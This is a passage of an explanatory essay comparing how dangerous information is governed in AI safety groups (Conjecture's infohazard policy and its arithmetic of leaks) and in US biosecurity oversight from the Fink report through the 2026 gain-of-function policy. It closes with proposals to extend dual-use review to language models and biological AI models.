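The founders replied that EleutherAI had never published everything. It weighed the benefits and risks of its releases and would not have released a model larger or more capable than any before it. But a public, decentralised community has trouble keeping information private. Many people worked on different projects under EleutherAI's name, and much of their discussion took place where anyone could read it. Conjecture's rules later classed posting in EleutherAI's public chat channels as equivalent to publishing.

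The founders wanted people to share information only deliberately, since it cannot be taken back, but said they did not want to make publishing as hard as possible. They also thought serious alignment work was almost certain to produce ways to improve capabilities.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) deals only with information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. It has a list of five presumed infohazards:

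1. Code that trains neural networks faster.
2. A new technique that trains them faster.
3. A new theory that leads to such techniques.
4. The fact that Conjecture has used or built a published technique to train networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

The last two contain no new technical knowledge. Conjecture wanted to hide them because they could draw attention to a promising technique, which makes them attention hazards in Bostrom's sense. The list gives no minimum for "faster", so even a tiny improvement could qualify.

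Every project is secret, private or public.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Every member and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture or another safety laboratory | Every member must agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
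| Public | Anyone | Already open, and nobody can reverse this |

When a project begins, its leader meets the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who at Conjecture was Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, what people have already written down about it, and who knows or needs to know. Then they choose a level of secrecy. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to accept unless he could show a good reason to refuse. Staff should make a technical project secret from the start if it could conceivably advance capabilities.

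Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about it and any details they may share more widely. Conjecture admits that the document is a minor security risk but considers it necessary for coordination. A member who wants to let someone into a secret talks to the project leader and then informs the other members. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepts, but only for reasons that the others don't know.

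Staff are supposed to pass on secrets by word of mouth where possible. They may tell colleagues that they work on a secret project, but nothing more. Taylor thought MIRI should have used this arrangement. If an outsider asks directly, staff should admit that they are following an infohazard policy and explain why.

Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job, including senior leaders. Connor Leahy, the company's CEO, decided whether a leak was deliberate. If he was the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decided instead. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

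Under the rules, making a project secret is much easier than releasing it. One person can usually get a project classed as secret, and a single member can then block its release. As one LessWrong reader pointed out, this means a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. Another reader worried that a busy coordinator would delay projects. A team might wait weeks for permission to consult a useful colleague, and later find that the wait had set it back by months.

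Conjecture also expected secrecy to be hard on its staff. Most of them were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and much of their conversation was about work. The company treated this strain partly as a security problem, since a lonely or stressed person is more likely to reveal a secret. It named two colleagues staff could confide in and considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects.

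### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture justified these small circles by calculating how the chance of keeping a secret falls as more people know it. If each of *n* people independently keeps the secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that chance is about 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent at 95 percent reliability, and 4 percent at 90 percent.

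| Reliability of each person | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that a secret shared with everyone in the company will leak. This is too strong for Conjecture's most optimistic case, in which 30 people would probably keep the secret. But for a 90 percent chance of keeping it, each person would need to be about 99.65 percent reliable, and few employers could be that sure of their staff.

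The figures are illustrative, since nobody measured how reliable Conjecture's employees were. They also leave out time, although Conjecture notes elsewhere that people keep a secret more easily for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that 30 people all keep it for five years is only about 22 percent. The assumption of independence, however, probably makes the results too pessimistic. Colleagues share training and habits, so they are likely to be careful or careless together, which raises the chance that nobody talks for the same average reliability.

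### Secrets between groups

Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked a secret, but not a researcher at another organisation. Ruthenis proposed a rule in 2023 for conversations between researchers at different organisations. His first wording, however, seemed to cover any information that would be an exfohazard according to anyone else's view of AI risk, even if the information had not come from that person.

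One reader thought this would be a terrible policy. Suppose Alice describes her research to a friend, and Bob, who isn't involved in it, considers it dangerous. The friend would apparently have to keep quiet, even if Alice was happy for the work to spread. Some people think almost everything about AI is hazardous, so any sufficiently worried person could silence everyone else.

Ruthenis replied that he had meant a narrower rule, under which only the person who shares the information can bind the listener to secrecy, so Bob's opinion doesn't count. The reader accepted this version but said it follows from a more general rule, that people shouldn't repeat what they hear if the teller wouldn't want them to. The objection therefore refutes the broad reading, and the narrow one adds little to ordinary confidentiality.

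Even the narrow rule is hard to follow honestly. Ruthenis admitted that hearing a secret might steer people towards a line of research until they rediscovered the idea, believed they had found it alone, and felt free to publish it. Kwa's team had much the same difficulty separating its own ideas from Soares's.

Some researchers prefer not to confide in colleagues at all. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, a safety researcher describes refusing to discuss how future AGI might work, even with others in the field. The researcher argues that any such opinion is either wrong or an infohazard, so colleagues should work on something else until a capabilities researcher publishes the answer.

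### What remains in 2026

Conjecture's policy was still online in August 2026, though its staff may no longer follow it. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI repeated that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. It has since turned towards policy and public communication and now does much less alignment research, so its nondisclosure rule, if it is still in force, covers far less work than it did in 2018.

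No AI safety group appears to have published a newer policy as detailed as Conjecture's. Anthropic has described deciding case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating AI and sending difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. It has revealed much less about how this review works than Conjecture has about its own policy. The more recent public frameworks have other purposes. RAND's 2025 guidelines concern biosecurity, and Navaie's four levels of disclosure are a proposal for the field.

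These practices all depend on trust between people who know one another. Conjecture said it relied on such trust when working with other organisations, where the main penalty for leaking a secret was a permanently ruined reputation. It thought this penalty was enough because the alignment field was small. The penalty would presumably weaken as the field grew and people dealt more often with strangers.

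Outsiders have little say in the decisions. Conjecture planned to consult trusted people before making private work public, and suggested Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers as examples. Another version of the rules, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), also requires this but names nobody. In both versions, the advisers can stop a release but not order one. An employee who thinks a secret should be public can ask the other members and the coordinator, but cannot appeal to anyone else if they refuse.

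## The life-sciences view: defined categories, committees and conditions on funding

When a biologist plans a dangerous experiment with American federal money, written criteria determine whether it needs review, people outside the research team carry out the review, and the government can withdraw its funding from anyone who evades it. MIRI and Conjecture instead settled the question among trusted colleagues. The United States built this system in stages from 2004 and replaced most of it in July 2026.

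### The Fink report

In 2001 a team in Australia reported that it had added a gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, and that the altered virus had unexpectedly killed mice that should have been immune, including some the team had vaccinated. Readers could easily guess that a similar change might help smallpox overcome the human vaccine. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) discussed this case among others. It is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee.

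The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine useless or a germ more lethal. About 400 American institutions already had biosafety committees to review genetic engineering, a procedure biologists knew well, and Fink's group wanted the seven kinds of experiment to need these committees' approval too. The group expected dual-use questions to come up more often as the government spent more on biodefence, because research on defending against a germ often poses the hardest dual-use problems.

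The report by Fink's group at the National Research Council recommended channels through which scientists and officials could tell each other about possible problems. It left decisions about publication to scientists and their journals, and the group did not want the government to prohibit whole areas of research. The group doubted that rules for Americans alone would achieve much, since people all over the world had the necessary knowledge and tools. It proposed an international forum to encourage similar measures elsewhere. *Module 1.0*, part of a Federation of American Scientists training course, calls the report the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of 2001.

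### NSABB and the definition of DURC

The Fink report also called for a permanent advisory board, and the government created NSABB in 2004. The board has up to 25 voting members, according to *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, a web page of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Their fields range from microbiology and plant health to law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board advises the government when asked and cannot approve or forbid experiments.

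NSABB's 2007 report, *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*, defined DURC as research that, "based on current understanding", can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that other people could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or military equipment.

Almost every phrase in this definition narrows it. "Reasonably anticipated" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "based on current understanding" means nobody has to foresee later discoveries. "Directly" leaves out basic findings that a terrorist could use only after much more research. The definition covers deliberate misuse, not laboratory accidents. In adopting the definition in 2012, the government narrowed it further by requiring a "significant threat with broad potential consequences", but also added national security to the things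 that research might threaten. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard has none of these limits.

NSABB drew up its own list of seven kinds of research that deserved an especially careful look. The federal policies of 2012, 2014 and 2026 all use versions of this list, which differs somewhat from Fink's.

| Fink report (2004) | Federal policies of 2012, 2014 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
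| Make a germ resist useful drugs | Make an agent resist prevention or treatment, or evade detection |
| Help a germ escape diagnosis or detection | Included in the entry above |
| Make a germ more virulent, or a harmless one dangerous | Make an agent's effects more harmful |
| Make a germ spread more easily | Make an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate |
| Change which species a germ infects | Change which species or tissues an agent infects |
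| Help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon | No separate entry |
| No entry | Make a population more susceptible to an agent |
| No entry | Create or revive an eradicated or extinct agent |

In 2007 these categories were only prompts, and research outside them could still meet the definition. In slides about its criteria, NSABB stressed that the DURC label meant only that a project might need special attention. Scientists could still do the work and publish the results.

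### Fifteen agents and seven effects

NSABB's framework was only advice until March 2012, when the government issued a policy for its own agencies. The policy came during a dispute over publishing experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), an NIH official's presentation to university administrators, used those experiments as its case study.

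The 2012 policy required agencies to check the life-sciences research they funded or carried out. A project counted as DURC only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, could be expected to produce one of the seven effects, and met the definition of DURC. The list included Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and highly pathogenic bird flu. NSABB's prompts had become required criteria. The rules were easy to apply because an administrator could clear most projects by looking at a list.

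If an agency thought it could not reduce a project's risks enough, it could ask the researchers to voluntarily remove details from their papers, classify the work as secret, or refuse or end the funding. The policy gave officials no general power to censor an unclassified paper.

A further policy, issued in September 2014, took effect a year later. It required each university or other research institution that worked with the listed agents to set up an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge the research.

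### One project under the 2014 policy

Suppose that in 2016 a university virologist has NIH money to study which mutations help H5N1 to infect mammals. The review goes as follows:

1. The virologist sees that H5N1 is on the list, refers the project to the review entity and gives an opinion on whether it could produce any of the seven effects.
2. The review entity agrees that the work could change which species the virus infects. It then considers whether the project meets the definition of DURC. If not, the project goes ahead under ordinary safety rules.
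3. If it does, the university informs NIH within 30 days. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits and has 90 days to draft a risk mitigation plan with the virologist.
4. NIH has 60 days to settle the final plan.
5. The virologist follows the plan, and the committee reviews it at least once a year.

The plan can change the experiment, require better security or specify in advance how the team will report its results. If the university breaks the rules, it can lose its grant for this project and federal money for its other life-sciences research.

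The people involved therefore discuss publication before anyone has a result to publish. Conjecture also chose a level of secrecy at the start of each project, but the project's leader and the company's CEO made that decision themselves. The virologist needs the agreement of NIH, which has no stake in being first to publish.

The local committee is less independent. At UNT Health, a university in Texas, for example, the review entity is the university's biosafety committee without the community members whom a biosafety committee must include (*Institutional Review Entity Charter*, 2026). The remaining reviewers have expertise that the virologist lacks, but presumably most of them share the virologist's employer.

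### Pandemic pathogens and the 2024 policy

The list of 15 agents did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so a scientist could make one of them more contagious without any DURC review. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. New guidance in 2017 allowed such work to resume under a separate review. A panel of federal health department officials had to review any project expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before an agency funded it. The term meant a germ that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The virologist with the H5N1 project might have had to satisfy this panel as well as the university's committee.

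WRVO's *Efforts To Prevent Misuse Of Biomedical Research Fall Short* (2017) reported that the National Academies had found serious shortcomings in the government's efforts to prevent misuse of biological research. The rules had also become hard to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping documents. Some impose requirements and others only offer guidance, and some apply only to certain agents or only to federally funded work.

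In May 2024 the White House combined the DURC and pandemic rules into one policy. It covered nine effects and many more agents than before, and kept a higher level of review for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, scientists who supported the policy thought existing restrictions were too weak and welcomed concrete rules on whether and how such work could go ahead.

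Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that the policy had approval from people who had often disagreed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus for being clearer and more specific, but criticised the government for keeping the details of its reviews from the public. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

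On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and directing agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying he was very disappointed by the delay. The replacement arrived in July 2026.

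| Year of policy | Research covered | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents and toxins, combined with seven effects | The federal agency |
| 2014 | The same | The institution, then the agency |
| 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | A panel from the federal department, before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents with nine effects, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the agency, and also the department for pandemic pathogens |
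| 2026 | Any biological agent, with seven outcomes and a risk of serious harm to society | The institution, the agency and one review body for the whole government |

### From a list to a test of consequences

The July 2026 policy drops the list of agents and covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm. It defines DGOF research by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table above, and it must be able to seriously harm society. The policy also prohibits federally funded work on mirror organisms, so far hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

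Outcomes that led to a review in 2014 can now rule out federal funding, at home or abroad. Agencies may still fund "potential DGOF" research, which could produce one of the outcomes but on closer review does not meet the definition of DGOF. Purely computational research is mostly exempt. A separate part of the policy bars funding for life-sciences research that involves countries or institutions of concern, and requires agencies to check safety standards before funding other research abroad.

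The policy gives more weight to a project's likely consequences than to the name of the organism, which addresses Lewis and colleagues' complaint that the old list missed some work. But the old list also made it easy to see when the DURC rules did not apply, so a microbiologist who worked on an unlisted bacterium could ignore them. Now every life scientist with federal funding must judge whether an experiment might have one of seven broad effects, and how much harm might follow.

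Suppose the same virologist applies to NIH again after the new system is running. Before submitting the proposal, the virologist must classify the proposed research as DGOF, potential DGOF or neither, and attest to the classification in writing. If it might fall into either of the first two categories, the virologist and the university's review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A university-appointed official then certifies that the application is truthful. NIH checks the attestation. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, and passes them to an independent third-party review body, which is supposed to make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days for certain emergencies and national security projects. NIH makes the final decision.

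The original H5N1 experiment would have trouble getting that far. Its purpose is to learn how the virus could infect other species, and a virus that did so might cause a pandemic. The virologist would probably have to redesign the work so that it could not produce such a virus. The 2026 policy requires the mitigation plan to ensure that no DGOF research takes place, whereas in 2016 the plan would have described how to do a risky experiment safely.

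### Attestations, audits and penalties

Besides reviewing proposals, the new body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of each year's negative attestations, which are statements that a project is not covered. Even at the maximum rate, a false statement would have a 75 percent chance of not being audited. Someone who made one every year for five years would have about a 24 percent chance of having none of them audited. These figures assume that each audit is an independent draw, and they leave out the checks that the university and the funding agency make before a project is funded.

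Researchers or institutions that break the rules may lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That legal term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from those who defraud it. Since a researcher's violation may count as the employer's, a university has good reason to check its scientists' answers.

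Work can also become dangerous unexpectedly, as the mousepox experiment did. A researcher who finds that a project may now be DGOF must stop at once and inform the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise such research can face the same penalties as those who fail to report it. Conjecture, by contrast, promised leniency for honest mistakes. The federal rule gives researchers a strong reason to watch for danger, but it may also tempt someone who notices a problem late to keep quiet.

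The policy has far fewer requirements for publishing. A mitigation plan may include limits on sharing information or a promise to alert a journal before submission. If a journal asks about risky work, authors must describe their precautions and the status of their review. ASPR only recommends that journals consider special procedures for such papers. DURC covered knowledge that others could misuse, whereas the new category focuses on what an experiment does to an organism. The 2026 policy therefore controls experiments more strictly than DURC did, but it is a less obvious model for deciding whether to publish a finished result.

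### The case for official review

Defenders of this kind of system value criteria that researchers can read before starting work. ASPR argues that the 2026 policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with one clear standard. If the standard is public, scientists can challenge a reviewer who misreads it, and outsiders can criticise it. Nobody outside MIRI could do either when Soares decided which of his ideas his team could share.

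They also want review to come before the experiment, when there is no result to leak and nobody has spent years on the work or hopes to build a career on it. Once the work is complete, reviewers can only ask the researchers to withhold part of it. Kosoy made a similar point about AI when she advised researchers to avoid starting work they would have to hide.

Reviewers can contribute knowledge that the author lacks. The new federal body must include experts in biosafety, cybersecurity, clinical medicine, law enforcement and ethics, among other fields, and intelligence agencies must have a chance to share information with it. A virologist may understand a mutation better than anyone else but not know who is trying to build a weapon. The virologist also stands to gain from approval, so review by people with no conflict of interest is useful even when they know less about the virus.

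Finally, official review leaves records and carries penalties. The review body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, and agencies must keep attestations for audit. The government defends the policy mainly by citing its duty to the people who pay for research and would suffer from an outbreak. In a statement from HHS, the federal health department, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to replace "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy a paradigm shift. He also asked scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, even if it falls outside the rules.

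### Objections to the 2026 policy

The critics' main complaint is that the criteria are unclear; few reject review itself. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is damaging because he had supported stricter controls for years and had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity. Gronvall was harsher and thought the government intended to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

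The most specific criticism came from ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, which called the definitions broad and the penalties high, and found the boundary between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous. The boundary determines whether a project is forbidden or only needs review, and it depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome and the potential for one. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about a vaccine project, and a researcher who risks five years without grants may choose another subject.

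The suspensions that began in 2025 suggest that this fear is reasonable. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics quoted in the article object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. Tuberculosis was not on the 2012 list of agents, so its prominence among the paused projects shows how broadly cautious officials can apply a test that has no list. It does not show that the new review body would forbid the projects.

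Other critics think the government has chosen the wrong remedy. Allen Segal of ASM says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. The government replies that the policy still permits vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The policy does permit these products, but some of the research behind them involves finding out how a germ escapes immunity or resists a drug, and both are among the seven outcomes.

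Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. Defenders of the new committee have a fair answer to the first question, since funding agencies used to review their own grants. The second is harder for them because the funding agencies set up the committee and officials may sit on it, so it is independent of the researcher and the university but not of the government.

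The policy also acknowledges a gap. It bans federal funding for DGOF research but does not outlaw the research, which only Congress could do. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must report risky work funded by others, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The Fink report had warned that rules for Americans alone would do little, and conditions on federal grants don't cover all Americans.

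### What was in place by December 2026

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the government released it on 28 July. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions and a list of foreign entities of concern. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities and appoint a responsible official. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) counted the agencies' deadlines from the release date, which would make them about a week later.

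As of its latest entry, on 16 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. No announcement of the guidance, the review body or the list of foreign entities appears to have followed by early December, though an agency may have acted without much publicity. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency's own requirements are ready and the review body exists, so researchers on those projects have so far had no review that could end the pause.

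### Where DURC survives

The term DURC remains in use outside American federal policy. Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature* and many related journals, includes a section on DURC in its reporting form for life-science authors. The World Health Organization uses the term in its nonbinding guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences. Many American universities still have committees and procedures they created for DURC and can now adapt to the new rules.

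Germany has extended the idea beyond biology. Its largest research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, run a joint committee on "security-relevant research". They adapted the American definition to cover direct misuse of findings from any discipline, and they encourage universities and institutes to set up local ethics committees to advise researchers on such cases. These committees mostly give advice and can't cut off funding as the American system can, but computer scientists can consult them as readily as virologists.

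## Attempts to bring dual-use review into AI research

DURC review depends on a list of effects that make an experiment dangerous, so anyone applying it to AI has to decide what the equivalent effects would be. Two ethics researchers rewrote the whole list for language models. Biosecurity specialists have mostly limited their adaptations to AI models that work with biological data.

### Seven criteria for language models

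Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argued that powerful research on generative AI should count as DURC. They suggested looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence, rather than the mere possibility of misuse. It would be strange, for example, to blame the manufacturer of a kitchen knife for a stabbing.

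Grinbaum and Adomaitis argued that language models have this potential because people can use them for fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and because individuals and small organisations can copy or adapt them cheaply. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require rare materials that international bodies monitor. They also considered the objection that germs exist in nature while people make AI, and replied that the altered H5N1 viruses in the disputed bird flu experiments had not existed in nature either.

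They then took NSABB's seven categories and wrote a counterpart to each.

| NSABB's category | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Make an agent's effects more harmful | Help with malicious activities such as disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| Disrupt immunity or the effect of a vaccine | Outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking, or insert errors that are hard to detect |
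| Make an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, without a robust means of control |
| Make an agent more stable, transmissible or easier to disseminate | Disguise malicious code or intent, and produce text faster than people can check it |
| Change which species or tissues an agent infects | Lower the cost of misuse, so that more people can attempt it |
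| Make a population more susceptible | Make society more dependent on AI-generated content |
| Create a new agent or revive an extinct one | Give rise to new kinds of harm, or apply known attacks in new ways |

These criteria select a wide range of research. Suppose a team makes a translation model small enough to run on a cheap phone. The lower cost lets more people misuse it, which meets the fifth criterion, and more people will come to rely on it, which meets the sixth. Its mistakes may be hard to spot in a contract or a prescription, so it arguably meets the second as well. A team that trains a model to break into power stations would also qualify, and the criteria don't help a reviewer decide which project needs attention first.

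NSABB's categories are narrower because they concern the effects an experiment would have on a biological agent, and most experiments would have none of these effects. Most of the new entries describe language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose no counterpart to the 2012 policy's list of agents, and they apply their criteria to the whole field instead of to individual projects. The word "powerful" could narrow the category, but they don't say how powerful a model has to be.

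This breadth matters less for the purpose they stress most, which is political. They think that officially treating language models as DURC would show that governments understand how much these systems may change society. A broad label is enough for that, even though a committee couldn't use it to decide which papers to read.

### Who is responsible, and for what

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want a DURC framework to divide responsibility among everyone who contributes to a harmful result. For a chatbot, this could include the programmers, the people who choose the training data, the manufacturer, a company that builds a service on the model, and the user. They compare researchers to parents, whose responsibility for their children has limits. Williams-Jones (2026) similarly argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the risks of other people repurposing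 their work.

Dividing responsibility is fair to researchers, but somebody still has to make each decision. Under the 2014 policy, the virologist, the university and NIH each had a defined task, and the two institutions had deadlines. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend that someone write comparable rules for AI, without proposing who should do what. Their other recommendations are more concrete:

1. Test models for deliberate abuse with standard benchmarks, and for unintended harm with independent human testers.
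2. Check training data for bias and quality.
3. Put hidden watermarks in machine-written text so that people can tell it from human writing.
4. Keep controls in proportion to the risks, so that filters don't make a model's language bland.

Only the first of these resembles DURC review, and it applies to a model that already exists. None covers when a researcher should hold back a paper. The list also includes both dull prose and cyberattacks, whereas the American government reserved the DURC label for significant threats with broad consequences.

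Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. Restrictions could prevent people from sharing models online, and less established teams might struggle to comply. Guidelines for biologists have told them to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which is hard to do in a laboratory. Weighing risks against benefits is difficult even for a virus experiment, and it is harder for a language model because it is not designed for a particular purpose. The two researchers also concede that any such framework would lack "teeth", because governments have less influence over companies that pay for their own research and rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another.

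### Ethics committees and early checks

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) examines the challenges of applying dual-use frameworks to AI, including the difficulty of balancing its benefits and risks. Because AI is hard to govern, Brenneis wants precautions to start early in a project. Under the modest measures Brenneis proposes, researchers would use checklists and pre-registration, which generally means filing a study plan before starting the study. Ethics committees would review dual use through a process tailored to AI, much as they already review medical research.

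The comparison with medicine is limited because a medical ethics committee mainly protects the people who take part in a study, and can ask the researchers exactly what will happen to them. People harmed by the misuse of an AI model usually have no connection to the project. A committee reviewing AI research would therefore need members who understand crime, security and AI, and would have to consider what outsiders might do with the results.

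Germany has begun preparing committees for dual-use review. *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research for committees for ethics*, by Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, came out of a federally funded project. Brenneis is one of the eleven people who wrote it. It is meant for the local committees on security-relevant research that the DFG and the Leopoldina have encouraged.

A checklist takes less work than a committee review, but the person who fills it in usually wants the project to go ahead. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that biases and limited knowledge make scientists likely to misjudge the risks and benefits of their own work. It proposes sharing the task with people who are more likely to reach unbiased and comprehensive conclusions.

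Journals seem unlikely to catch much of what researchers miss. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) cite a 2015 study in which 11 percent of senior editors at engineering and technology journals said they had come across dual-use questions in submitted papers. The study predates modern language models, and it can't show whether the other editors received no such papers or failed to recognise them. Awareness of the problem goes back at least to 1986, when computer science students at the Technical University of Darmstadt adopted a picture of a baby holding an assault rifle as their mascot.

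### From experiments to capabilities

Biosecurity specialists had an easier task adapting DURC for biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, because DURC already covered the harms they feared. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) takes the dangerous outcomes listed in the 2024 American policy and describes AI capabilities that could help someone achieve each of them. For example, an experiment that changes which species a virus infects corresponds to a model's ability to design genes or proteins with that effect, and one that makes a toxin stronger corresponds to the ability to design toxic molecules.

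A university can impose conditions on an experiment in a particular laboratory, but anyone with a copy of a model can use it to repeat the same kind of design work long after the original project has ended. Pannu and colleagues therefore want developers to test models before releasing them. Developers would also decide in advance how much of a capability would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model had it, such as limiting access to approved users.

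Pannu and colleagues oppose basing these tests on a list of pathogens, because biologists can now combine parts of different organisms and a model might help with a pathogen that nobody thought to list. Lists are easy to follow, though, and remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. The July 2026 policy also dropped its list of agents, and critics then complained that its boundaries were unclear. Pannu and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by turning each capability into a standard test with a measurable result.

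Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a germ that spreads can do far more damage than a toxin. This makes their approach much more selective than Grinbaum and Adomaitis's. A model that predicts crop yields, for example, would have none of the listed capabilities. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of their examples in the laboratory, generating viral variants that evade immunity. They add that it would be valuable to learn that most biological models can't do any of these things.

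Tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to design. Evaluators can question a chatbot, but they need other tasks for a model that completes genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, adapted an existing benchmark for predicting how proteins behave. Somebody has to make a designed virus to be certain that it works, and making it could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. The American government has asked for harmless substitutes.

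Test results can themselves be hazardous. According to Pannu and colleagues, some companies have kept the contents of their biosecurity tests private because they consider those contents information hazards. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, by contrast, want developers to publish test results with the model. Pannu and colleagues suggest that developers share their tests with one another and with governments through a secure channel. This would let others check the tests, though the public would still have to trust the people with access.

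### Review before a model exists

A test can find a capability only after someone has paid to train the model, and by then the developers want to publish. In biology, they often release the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a survey of 1,107 biological AI tools that examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between how open a tool was and how much it could help with misuse, so developers do not seem to have restricted the riskier tools more than the others.

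Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose holding the review before training starts. They argue that this is feasible because many biological models have a narrow purpose that their makers know from the outset. For example, researchers built EVEScape specifically to predict which mutations let a virus escape the immune system, so a committee could have discussed its risks before anyone wrote any code.

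A project would need review if its developers could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Reviewers would score the risks and benefits separately, then combine the scores. They could recommend precautions, such as leaving certain viruses out of the training data, offering the model only through a controlled service, or omitting details from the paper. As a last resort, they could advise the team not to build the model.

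Hanke and colleagues would also let reviewers make conditional agreements. A team might promise in advance to give only approved users access to its model if the model can design viable variants of viruses that were not in its training data. This would make it harder for the team to argue for an exception once it had an impressive result to publish.

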